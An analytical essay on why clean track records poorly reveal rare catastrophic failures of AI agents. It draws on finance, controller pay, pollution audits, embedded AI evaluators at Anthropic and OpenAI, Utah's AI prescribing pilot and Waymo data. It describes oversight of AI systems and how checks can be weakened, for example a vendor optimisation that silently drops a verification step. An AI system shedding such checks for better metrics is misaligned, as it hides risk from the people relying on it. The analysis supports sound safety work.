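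Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a good record can be used to argue against further checks. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the plane. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. The tanker's record was genuine, but the subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX, and Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

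Kroll and colleagues see similar habits in AI development. Companies reward staff for releases and growth, safety reviewers can't veto a launch, and customers come to depend on products that the developer still calls a beta. This is the judgment of experts in safety and technology, who don't measure how common the habits are or how much they raise the risk.

Direct evidence that firms relax their review of AI work after good results is also thin. The closest case in Kroll and colleagues' paper is an Uber test car that struck and killed a person in 2018. A safety driver was supposed to take over when the automated system failed, but footage from inside the car showed lapses in that backup. Kroll and colleagues explain this with older research on automation, which found that people who only supervise a machine become complacent and lose track of what is happening. In such cases an individual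 relaxes, which can harm a firm even if it hasn't changed any of its rules. Amazon's decision to require peer review after the Kiro outage suggests that some changes had previously gone ahead without it, but doesn't show whether earlier success was the reason.

The software industry has one established defense against pressure to launch. In site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, managers agree in advance on how much failure they will tolerate, called an "error budget". If a service exceeds it, the team delays new features. Kroll and colleagues admire this approach because it commits leaders before the argument starts. An error budget would do little about Agent T, though. Outages happen often enough to use up a budget, but T's months without failures would leave it untouched and seem to justify taking more risk.

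### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Foster and Young proved that a fund manager can produce almost any pattern of gains and losses by selling options. An AI vendor has no equivalent of the options market, so to turn S into T it must find a real change that makes the agent visibly better most of the time and much worse on rare occasions. Many improvements don't fit this pattern, since a better model may make fewer mistakes of every kind.

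There is no theorem that an incompetent AI vendor can copy a competent vendor's record. An agent that can't read invoices will fail in its first week, no matter what risks it takes. An excellent record is also less suspicious for an AI agent than for an investment fund. Competition among traders removes easy profits, so investors should worry about a fund that beats the market every year without apparent risk. But AI agents do improve from one version to the next, and a firm that treated every improvement as a sign of hidden tail risk would reject a lot of good software.

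The vendor also has more chances to discover the agent's tail risk. If 100 firms use Agent T and their losses are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one will have a loss within three months. An honest vendor that hears about these losses can repair the agent long before most customers know about the problem. A fund manager with a single fund gets no such early evidence. This is the best reason to expect less hidden tail risk in AI than in finance. But it depends on customers reporting their losses and on the copies failing at different times, since 100 loss-free records from copies that all fail together are no more informative than one.

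None of this changes the calculation for the 100 firms, because they choose T for its results, however it came to exist. A vendor can also easily find ways to trade safety for better everyday results. Checking a supplier's new bank details by telephone takes time, and a coding agent that asks permission before deleting anything is more annoying than one that doesn't. Suppose the vendor of S tries 20 small changes and keeps the one that saves a test customer the most money over three months. Nineteen of them save up to $10,000 a month, and the twentieth drops the telephone check and saves $20,000 a month. The vendor will keep the twentieth change 97% of the time, turning S into T, even if nobody on its staff realizes what the telephone check was for.

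That trade could also be worse than the one Foster and Young's imitator offers. The imitator sells bets at fair prices, so investors lose only the fees on average. No market sets a fair price for dropping a telephone check, so the $20,000 might come with an expected loss of $5,000 a month, which would be a bargain, or of $500,000.

### The case that organizations are too cautious

Several economists and computer scientists worry about the opposite mistake. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), users know roughly how good an AI is overall but can't tell which tasks it will get wrong. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 meters, where the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the span a person is on at a random point of the crossing averages 6.8 meters.

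Suppose a bridge's supports are 5 meters apart on average, and a walker needs spans shorter than 6 meters. A walker who can't see where the supports are is right to stay off the bridge, but loses the use of every safe span. This is why Gans thinks fear of rare catastrophic failures can make firms too slow to adopt a useful tool. The example also supports the opposite worry, because a buyer who trusts the 5-meter average will walk onto the bridge. Both problems come from not knowing where the tool fails, so telling users where it fails would help with both.

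Old safeguards can also outlive their purpose. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) model organizations that can either follow a fixed rule or use AI predictions to decide case by case. When a wrong decision does much more harm than a right one does good, fixed rules remain attractive and organizations gain less from adopting AI. In their example, based on the three little pigs, a town whose building code requires brick keeps building in brick after the wolves have gone. The reverse happened at NASA. The difference may be who can cancel the safeguard, since removing a building code requires a change in the law, whereas a payments approver is a monthly budget item that the organization can cut.

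Some evidence suggests that organizations have been careful where mistakes are most serious. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues for treating AI as a "normal technology", draws on a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple methods that were decades old. According to the essay, safety is a major reason, and slow adoption will probably continue in such fields, partly because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce it.

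One of the essay's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. Hospitals are among the most cautious and heavily regulated buyers, yet they still accepted a misleading record. A firm faces far fewer obstacles when it adopts an AI agent to pay its suppliers.

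Data on actual use seem more reassuring. Chawla, Singh and colleagues, in *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, had six AI models rate the risk and benefit of using AI for 609 tasks in computer jobs, with an expert checking the work. The models rated 74 tasks as high-risk, mostly in cybersecurity. In records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, ten tasks accounted for most of the conversations the researchers could match to a computer job, and none of the ten was high-risk. High-risk tasks were rare in the rest of the data too.

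This is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. Only 12% of the tasks were high-risk, so ten tasks picked at random would include none of them about 27% of the time. The six human experts agreed with 93% of the risk ratings they checked, but they saw the models' ratings before giving their own. More important, a count of conversations doesn't measure how much damage each could do. Agent T's ordinary work, paying invoices, might well get a medium rating, but its danger comes from how much money it can send without approval, which isn't part of a task description.

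### Telling drift from caution

The same firm can be slow to adopt AI and later drift toward less oversight. A firm that has only read about AI disasters may refuse an agent for years, then start removing checks once it has the agent and nothing goes wrong. Surveys of how many firms use AI can detect the delay but not the removal of checks, so slow adoption is poor evidence against drift.

The approvals example suggests a way to tell them apart. A firm is too cautious if it has good evidence for T's odds and still refuses T with approvals in place, since that version is worth at least $5,000 a month more than S. A firm that accepts this version is drifting if it later drops the approvals only because nothing has gone wrong. It isn't drifting if the vendor has since fixed the forged-invoice problem and someone has tested the fix. A researcher would therefore need to know when each firm changed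 its checks, what evidence it had at the time, and how many checks remain.

A stronger test could compare firms that start using the same agent in the same month. By chance, some will have an early loss and others won't. Suppose the vendor tells all of them about every loss, so that they have the same information about the agent. If the firms without a loss of their own then give it wider permissions and review less of its work than the firms that had one, their good luck is making them less careful.

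## How should the people who look for rare failures be paid?

A firm worried about Agent T could hire a risk controller, whose job is to find and limit risks. But it would struggle to tell whether she was doing the job, because a controller who does nothing all year will usually have a clean record too.

Suppose the controller could halve Agent T's monthly chance of a $5 million loss, from 1% to 0.5%, by working hard. That would save the firm $300,000 a year on average and raise the chance of a year without a loss from 89% to 94%. If the firm pays her a bonus for every year without a loss, working hard makes her only 5.5 percentage points more likely to get it. If she wants at least $10,000 a year extra for the harder work, the bonus has to be about $181,000, and she would still collect it 89% of the time if she didn't work hard.

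The firm could not recover all of this money by lowering the controller's salary, because an idle controller expects about $160,000 from the bonus. If controllers normally earn $150,000, she would have to pay the firm $10,000 a year. The bonus has to be larger when disasters are rarer. If T's monthly chance of a loss were 0.1% and hard work halved it, the bonus would have to be about $1.7 million, and an idle controller would still collect it almost every year.

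### The dispute over controllers' pay in banking

After the 2008 crisis, the US Federal Reserve reviewed how large banks paid their staff. Its October 2011 report, quoted in *Incentive Compensation for Risk Managers when Effort is Unobservable* (Kupiec, 2013), warned of a conflict of interest if controllers' bonuses depend heavily on the financial results of the business they oversee. The Fed concluded that controllers' incentives should be independent of that business. For example, a controller whose bonus is a share of the payments department's savings earns more, in most years, by letting the firm choose Agent T.

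Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, called this guidance "exactly backward". He argues that if a controller's pay doesn't depend on how the business turns out, she has no financial reason to make an effort that nobody can see.

His model has one bank, one loan and two controllers. If the loan is scaled up to $1,000, the borrower either repays $1,200 or defaults, and after a default the bank recovers either $950 or $450. An underwriter screens applicants and, by working hard, raises the chance of full repayment from 80% to 90%. A loss-mitigation manager prepares for defaults, for example by securing collateral, and by working hard raises the chance of the better recovery from 50% to 90%. With no effort from either, the bank receives $1,100 on average. The underwriter's effort adds $50. The loss-mitigation manager's effort adds $40, or only $20 if the underwriter is also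 working hard, because a default is then less likely.

If the bank could see effort, it would pay a higher wage to whoever made it. Since it can't, it has to pay for outcomes. The underwriter gets a bonus only if the borrower repays in full, and the smallest bonus that makes hard work worthwhile is

*g* / (increase in the probability of full repayment),

where *g* is the extra pay that would compensate for the effort. (The $181,000 above comes from the same formula.) With an ordinary wage of $10 and a *g* of $1.25, as in Kupiec's slides, the underwriter gets $12.50 if the loan succeeds and nothing otherwise. An idle underwriter then expects $10 and a hardworking one $11.25.

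By the same reasoning, the loss-mitigation manager gets a fixed $8.44, plus $31.25 if the borrower defaults and the bank still recovers $950. She earns no bonus if the borrower never defaults, because that outcome gives no information about how well she prepared for a default. This half of the model is the more useful one for Agent T, whose controller could earn a similar bonus when a forged invoice arrives and the firm stops it.

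Kupiec then lets the bank borrow from depositors whom the government insures for free. In the worst outcome, the government covers $300 that the bank can't repay. If nobody makes an effort, that outcome has a 10% chance, so the guarantee is worth $30 to the bank. Good risk control removes most of this subsidy. In an example where effort costs more than it did above, the bank expects to make $112 if it pays both controllers to work hard and $115 if it pays only the underwriter. It therefore pays only the underwriter, even though this raises the chance of the worst outcome from 1% to 5%. Without the insurance, it would have paid both to work hard.

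The problem is worse when a bank cannot observe how hard its staff work and has to motivate them with bonuses. Kupiec assumes that the insurer honors the wages of a failed bank's staff but cancels their bonuses, so a bank that has to use bonuses pays more of the cost of risk control itself.

The insurance result applies well beyond banks. If a firm's suppliers would bear Agent T's whole loss, the firm has no financial reason to hire a controller, however well designed her contract is.

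Kupiec's case against the Fed is less convincing because his model leaves out the person the Fed was worried about, a trader or loan officer who wants to take a bad risk and wants the controller to ignore it. The bank in the model also knows exactly how much effort improves the odds. A firm that knew that much about Agent T would never have trusted its clean record. The two sides may also be closer than Kupiec suggests, since the passage he quotes objects to tying controllers' pay to the financial results of the business, which would not obviously rule out a bonus for catching forged invoices.

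*Why Risk Managers?* (Kishore, 2018) models a trader and a controller. The trader needs large bonuses to work hard on an investment, but large bonuses also tempt the trader to choose investments that are too risky. The bank can solve this by paying the trader the bonuses and having a controller, who doesn't need large bonuses, approve the investments. This supports the Fed's side, but only because Kishore assumes the controller learns how risky an investment is without any effort. That assumption is roughly true for someone judging a loan application already on her desk, but false for someone looking for a flaw in Agent T that nobody has found yet. Kupiec is right that people doing that job need to be rewarded for effort.

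Paying people well to find rare failures may not help if nobody listens to them. In Kishore's model, a chief executive sometimes overrules a cautious controller, and does so more often when the risky investment is more profitable. Before 2008, chief executives at several banks ignored warnings from their risk managers.

### What happened at real banks

One good study has tested Kupiec's prediction that controllers on a fixed wage will do little. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid its loan officers by how much they lent and paid its controllers a fixed salary. Controllers reviewed an application only if the borrower's credit rating or the size of the loan relative to the property's value crossed a set limit.

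Berg compared loans on either side of the limits, and loans made before and after the bank tightened those limits in May 2009. Review by a controller cut defaults by more than half. Among borrowers with fairly good ratings, for example, 5.26% defaulted within two years when the loan was just small enough for a loan officer to approve alone. When the loan was larger and a controller had to approve it, 1.77% defaulted, even though these loans looked riskier on paper.

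So people on a fixed salary can do this job well. The bank's controllers had other reasons to try, since the bank blamed them for excessive defaults and expected them to approve a certain share of applications. But about 3% of the bank's mortgages defaulted within two years, which is often enough for a careless controller to be noticed. Agent T fails less often, so its controller could be careless for years before anyone noticed.

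Studies of whole banks come closer to measuring tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of risk management for 72 US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the index's six parts concern the chief risk officer, who heads a bank's controllers: whether the bank has one, whether the officer is an executive officer, whether the officer is among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

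Tail risk here is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year, which was 4.7% for the typical bank. When a bank's risk-control index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower. A comparison across banks gave a smaller difference, about 5%. Banks with stronger controls before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

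This is decent evidence for strong risk departments but not much evidence about pay. Banks had to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in only a fifth of cases. In the other cases, Ellul and Yerramilli used a figure just below the fifth executive's pay. They also tested relative pay separately from the rest of the index and found no significant connection with tail risk once they looked at changes within the same bank. The lower tail risk during the crisis seemed to come mainly from better board committees.

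Subprime lenders could make careless loans and sell them to investors. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found that stronger risk departments partly reduced this temptation. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, reports that the 2009 paper measured strength by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five best-paid executives, and that lenders where this share was larger had fewer defaults. But Ellul and Yerramilli describe a similar measure from the same paper as a gauge of the chief financial officer's power, so it isn't certain whose pay mattered.

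Both studies measure how much a controller earns, but the Fed and Kupiec disagree about what her pay should depend on. High pay may simply show that the bank takes its controller seriously.

A bank's culture makes the results even harder to interpret. Careful banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, just as they may be more likely to adopt pay contracts that reward prudence. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker controls than other banks in the following years, and didn't strengthen them any more than the others did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but a bank that becomes more cautious could still cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this by using changes at other banks of similar size to predict each bank's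 index, and got similar results. This helps, although banks of similar size may have more in common than their risk controls.

Evidence from the Dodd-Frank Act is more discouraging. After 2010, the Act required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size limits with banks just below them. In a sample of 94 banks, neither requirement reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. The paper cites other researchers who found the same thing and called it "moral licensing", meaning roughly that people who have done something responsible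 feel freer to take risks.

Both sets of results can be right. The law created a post without ensuring that its holder had any influence, and a bank can easily fill such a post to satisfy its supervisors. An AI company could likewise announce a head of safety without changing anything.

### Who chooses the evaluator, and who can silence one

The best evidence on who should pay comes from pollution audits. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.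 In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution. The reform changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from central payment. But they are strong evidence that an auditor who depends on a client for work will tend to report what the client wants.

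The repeated measurements would be harder to use for Agent T. Someone who revisits a dirty chimney will usually find it dirty again, but a second evaluator who repeats an ordinary test of T will probably see no failure, just as the first did.

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,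 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements remove the crudest form of control, a veto over the report. They don't go as far as the reform in Gujarat, because the companies still choose their assessors. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but an AI company can presumably let a voluntary agreement lapse. An assessor that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to be tactful. METR may be less exposed to this pressure because it works inside both companies and would still have access to one if it lost access to the other.

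The right to redact matters more for tail risk than for ordinary faults, because the case against a system may rest on a single finding. Redaction could remove the only paragraph about forgeries from a report on Agent T and leave every page about late payments and misfiled invoices. Some redactions are justified, such as removing instructions that a forger could use. Readers would be safer if an assessor could always state publicly that a redaction had changed the report's conclusions.

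Delaying a report also costs money. If 100 firms use Agent T and would stop once they read the report, delaying it by three months costs them $15 million on average. Waiting still makes sense if the vendor can fix the flaw in that time and publishing early would attract more forgers.

Controllers inside a company have more to lose than an assessor does. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

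The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public statements aren't enough to tell who is right. But any calculation of a controller's pay should include the risk of dismissal. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 and thinks that pressing an unwelcome finding has a 5% chance of costing her a year's salary. Her expected loss from speaking up is $20,000, which would cancel a $20,000 reward. Her colleagues may make the same calculation even after a justified dismissal, since they don't know the details. So even a company with good grounds for firing a safety researcher has reason to let someone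 outside management review the decision.

Evidence from banks offers some support for having someone above the chief executive protect controllers. Ellul describes a study by Aebi and colleagues in which banks did better during the 2008 crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. As with the other comparisons between banks, a careful culture could explain both the reporting line and the better performance.

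### What to pay for instead

A better contract for Agent T's controller would pay her a normal salary, set by someone other than the head of payments, with no bonus for a quiet year. Any extra pay should reward something she is unlikely to achieve by luck.

The firm could pay the controller a fee for each failure she finds that someone else can reproduce. If $10,000 worth of searching has a 50% chance of uncovering the problem with forged invoices, a fee of a little over $20,000 makes the search worthwhile for her, and she gets nothing if she doesn't search. The fee is far less than the $181,000 bonus, and fixing the flaw saves the firm $50,000 a month.

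But a controller who earns a fee per finding will look where flaws are common, which may not be where they do the most damage. She can also report one flaw as ten. Larger fees for more serious failures would help, but someone then has to judge how bad a failure would have been, and the vendor is likely to argue that it was minor. An engineer could leave a flaw in the system for a friend to find, then split the fee. And the fee pays nothing to a controller who searches Agent S thoroughly and correctly finds no serious problem, even though the firm wants to know that. The firm has to pay for that work through her salary, and it should check her records of what she tried.

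A firm can plant faults to judge a controller's work without waiting for a real failure. Each month, someone outside the controller's team slips 20 harmless forged invoices into the system, with any payments going to an account the firm owns. The firm pays the controller according to how many she catches. A careful controller might catch 16 and an idle one none, so the firm learns more about her effort in one month than it would in several years without a real failure.

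The controller could game this test by learning what the planted invoices look like. If they all come from suppliers that joined the system the day before, she needs to check only those suppliers' invoices. She could also block every invoice from a new supplier, which would catch all 20 forgeries along with hundreds of honest bills, so she should lose money for false alarms. Even if she is honest, the score covers only the kinds of forgery that someone at the firm thought to plant. A high score is therefore good evidence that she is paying attention, but much weaker evidence that she would catch a clever forger.

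Nobody whose pay depends on a score should supply the data behind it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, examined almost 250,000 loan applications handled by loan officers who had an incentive to lend more. The officers significantly manipulated customers' credit ratings, even though the ratings used only hard information, which should leave no room for opinion.

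The firm could also pay the controller for accurate forecasts. Each month she states a probability *f* that Agent T will cause a loss, and the firm deducts *K*(1 − *f*)² from her bonus if the loss happens and *Kf*² if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, her expected deduction is

*K*[*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*²] = *K*[(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)].

This is smallest when *f* equals *q*, so she does best on average by saying what she believes.

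The incentive almost vanishes for rare events. Let *K* be $100,000 and the true chance 1%. A controller who says 0% every month, without looking at anything, expects to lose only $10 a month more than one who correctly says 1%. In every month without a loss, she comes out $10 ahead, because only the accurate forecaster has a deduction. If the firm keeps whichever forecaster has the better score after three years, it will keep the one who says 0% about 70% of the time, repeating in its choice of controller the mistake it made with Agent T.

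Forecasts work better for things that happen often. For example, the controller could predict how many of next month's planted forgeries will get through. If 100 firms use Agent T, the vendor's own controller could predict how many near misses they will have in a month, which would be about four at the rate in the earlier example. Someone else would have to do the counting, since a controller who had forecast two near misses might be tempted to overlook two of the four.

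## How much trouble-free use would show that an AI system is safe?

Instead of paying someone to look for Agent T's flaw, the firm could wait to see whether a disaster happens. If T had a 1% chance of a disaster each month, it would be very unlikely to run for 25 years without one. After about 25 years without a disaster, the firm could therefore reasonably conclude that the monthly risk is below 1%.

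### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of no failure in any of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* if it would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so

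*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

At 95% confidence, one clean year with Agent T rules out only monthly risks above about 22%. (The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of clean months gives 25%, because it is rough for short records.) Ruling out a 1% monthly risk takes 299 clean months. Even then the firm couldn't be confident that Agent T is better than Agent S, because T's break-even risk is only 0.4% a month. Ruling out a risk that low takes 748 clean months, or about 62 years.

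Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it when a feared side effect has not occurred in a drug's trials. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

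Researchers studying a drug expected about 16 cases of liver trouble, so they also followed similar patients who did not take it. A firm may likewise need to compare its AI system with human clerks, because forgers fool clerks too.

### What a buyer should believe

To calculate the probability that Agent T is dangerous, which a 95% confidence limit doesn't give, a buyer needs a starting belief and Bayes' rule. The rule updates that belief by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the agent were dangerous with how likely it would be if the agent were safe.

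Suppose a buyer thinks T is equally likely to have a 1% monthly risk or no risk at all. After *n* clean months, the probability that T has the hidden tail is

0.5 × 0.99^*n* / (0.5 × 0.99^*n* + 0.5).

The probability that the system has a hidden tail risk is 47% after one trouble-free year, 44% after two and 23% after ten. It falls slowly because a trouble-free year is 89% likely even if the risk exists.

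The buyer doesn't have to be sure that T has no tail before choosing it, though. If the probability of the tail is *b*, T is worth $120,000 − *b* × $50,000 a month on average, which is more than S is worth once *b* falls below 40%. For this buyer, who started at 50%, that takes 41 clean months. A buyer who started at 90% would need 259. If the possible loss were $50 million, the buyer who started at 50% would need 317. The right trial length therefore depends heavily on the buyer's initial belief and the size of the possible loss.

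### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI from the startup Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 patients in the second stage, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move from one stage to the next, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

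If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the risk per patient could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 60 people harmed if the service went on to treat 10,000. An AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of seriously harming none of the first 500.

The evidence about the AI on its own is weaker still. If a physician stops a dangerous prescription in the first stage, nobody is harmed, so a clean result there partly reflects the physicians' work. The number of prescriptions that physicians reject in that stage would be more useful to know than the number of patients harmed. Only the second stage can show harm from unchecked prescriptions. If that stage brings the total to 500, it adds 400 patients and the limit is 0.75%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial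 intelligence prescribe acne treatments* instead describes the second stage as roughly 500 further patients.

The 95% agreement target is harder to meet than it may look. In an earlier Utah pilot of the company Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But the target still allows five disagreements in every 100 cases, so meeting it would show everyday accuracy and do little to rule out a rare disaster.

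Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the AI made no dangerous mistakes in them, the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes would be 0.03%. That would be much better evidence about bad prescriptions than the pilot provides, but the tests couldn't reveal unexpected reactions unless they involved patients who took the drugs.

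*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how hard the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The formula can account for how hard they looked. If reviewers would notice only a fraction *d* of failures, a clean record rules out only risks above about 3/(*dn*). In the pilot's third stage, *d* is at most 10% for errors that cause no noticeable side effect, so it would take at least 5,000 patients to learn as much about these errors as 500 fully reviewed cases would show.

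The pilot's short list of permitted drugs matters as much as the number of patients. KSL reports that the AI handles only mild to moderate acne and that any drug not applied to the skin goes to Nolla's clinicians. Leaving the most dangerous drugs off the list can cut the expected harm to a tenth on the first day, while doing so only by counting trouble-free patients would take ten times as many of them. A short list also makes the count more informative. If 500 patients were spread evenly over ten drugs, each drug would have only 50 patients and a limit of 6%.

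The list protects people only if Nolla can't extend it on its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla offer only the services in its approved proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers debated this question about aircraft decades ago. Navaie notes that commercial aviation has a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through use that an aircraft meets this target with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

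In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued that nobody could establish the reliability of life-critical software statistically, because the testing would take far too long. They also considered a popular remedy, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could confirm independence at such low rates without the testing that the voting was meant to avoid. A firm that has a second AI agent check Agent T's payments has the same problem, especially if both agents use the same underlying model.

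Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Their argument includes a useful rule of thumb for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has worked so far. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, the chance that *n* clean trials will be followed by another *n* is

(*n* + 1) / (2*n* + 1),

which is barely more than a half. A clean year with Agent T would justify only 52% confidence in a second one. That is too gloomy for most products, since few buyers seriously think an agent might fail every month. But a buyer who wants to be more confident than that has to get the confidence from somewhere other than the record.

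In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

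Some deaths would probably occur, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. Developers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human death rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would need even longer, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

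Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, across five metropolitan areas. It calculates that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. These numbers are too large for chance to explain the difference.

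There is less evidence on serious injuries, but it is still good. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, its cars had 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. That implies about three crashes instead of about 50. Luck may have kept the count low, but three crashes would be unlikely if the true expected number were above nine, and even nine would be a reduction of more than 80%. The calculation depends on Waymo's own estimate of how human drivers would have done in the same places.

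The record supports a strong claim about injuries but doesn't yet settle the question about deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, 270 million miles would produce about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the cars would be slightly short of Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles, and one death would raise that requirement to about 435 million.

Waymo has declined to draw conclusions from a short clean record. In the September 2025 release notes for its safety data, Waymo (2025) listed no reportable crashes in Atlanta but made no comparison with human drivers there, because its cars had driven too few miles. It added Atlanta to the comparison in 2026, after more than five million miles. A firm that has just finished a trouble-free three-month pilot of Agent T also has too little data to draw conclusions about its safety.

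### When the count misleads

All these calculations assume that the trials are alike. That assumption fails if the system's use changes, which is the peso problem again. Fadul told KSL that he hopes Nolla's AI will eventually treat patients as young as 13, and he sees promise in conditions such as urinary tract infections and influenza. Treating the first 500 adults with acne without trouble would provide almost no evidence that the system could safely treat an infection.

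Some evidence can carry over if the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer hazardous situations. The assessor starts 80% confident in the vehicle. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, that confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off because the remaining doubt is about things that more evidence from the old setting can't resolve.

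Updates to the model cause a similar problem. If Agent T's vendor releases a new version every six months, no version has more than six clean months, and each version's record rules out only monthly risks above 39%. Most updates are probably improvements, so discarding all the earlier evidence would usually be excessive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses safe operation before a change to support claims about safety after it, assuming that the change was an improvement. But an update that drops the telephone check on new bank details also looks like an improvement, so someone has to test that assumption separately.

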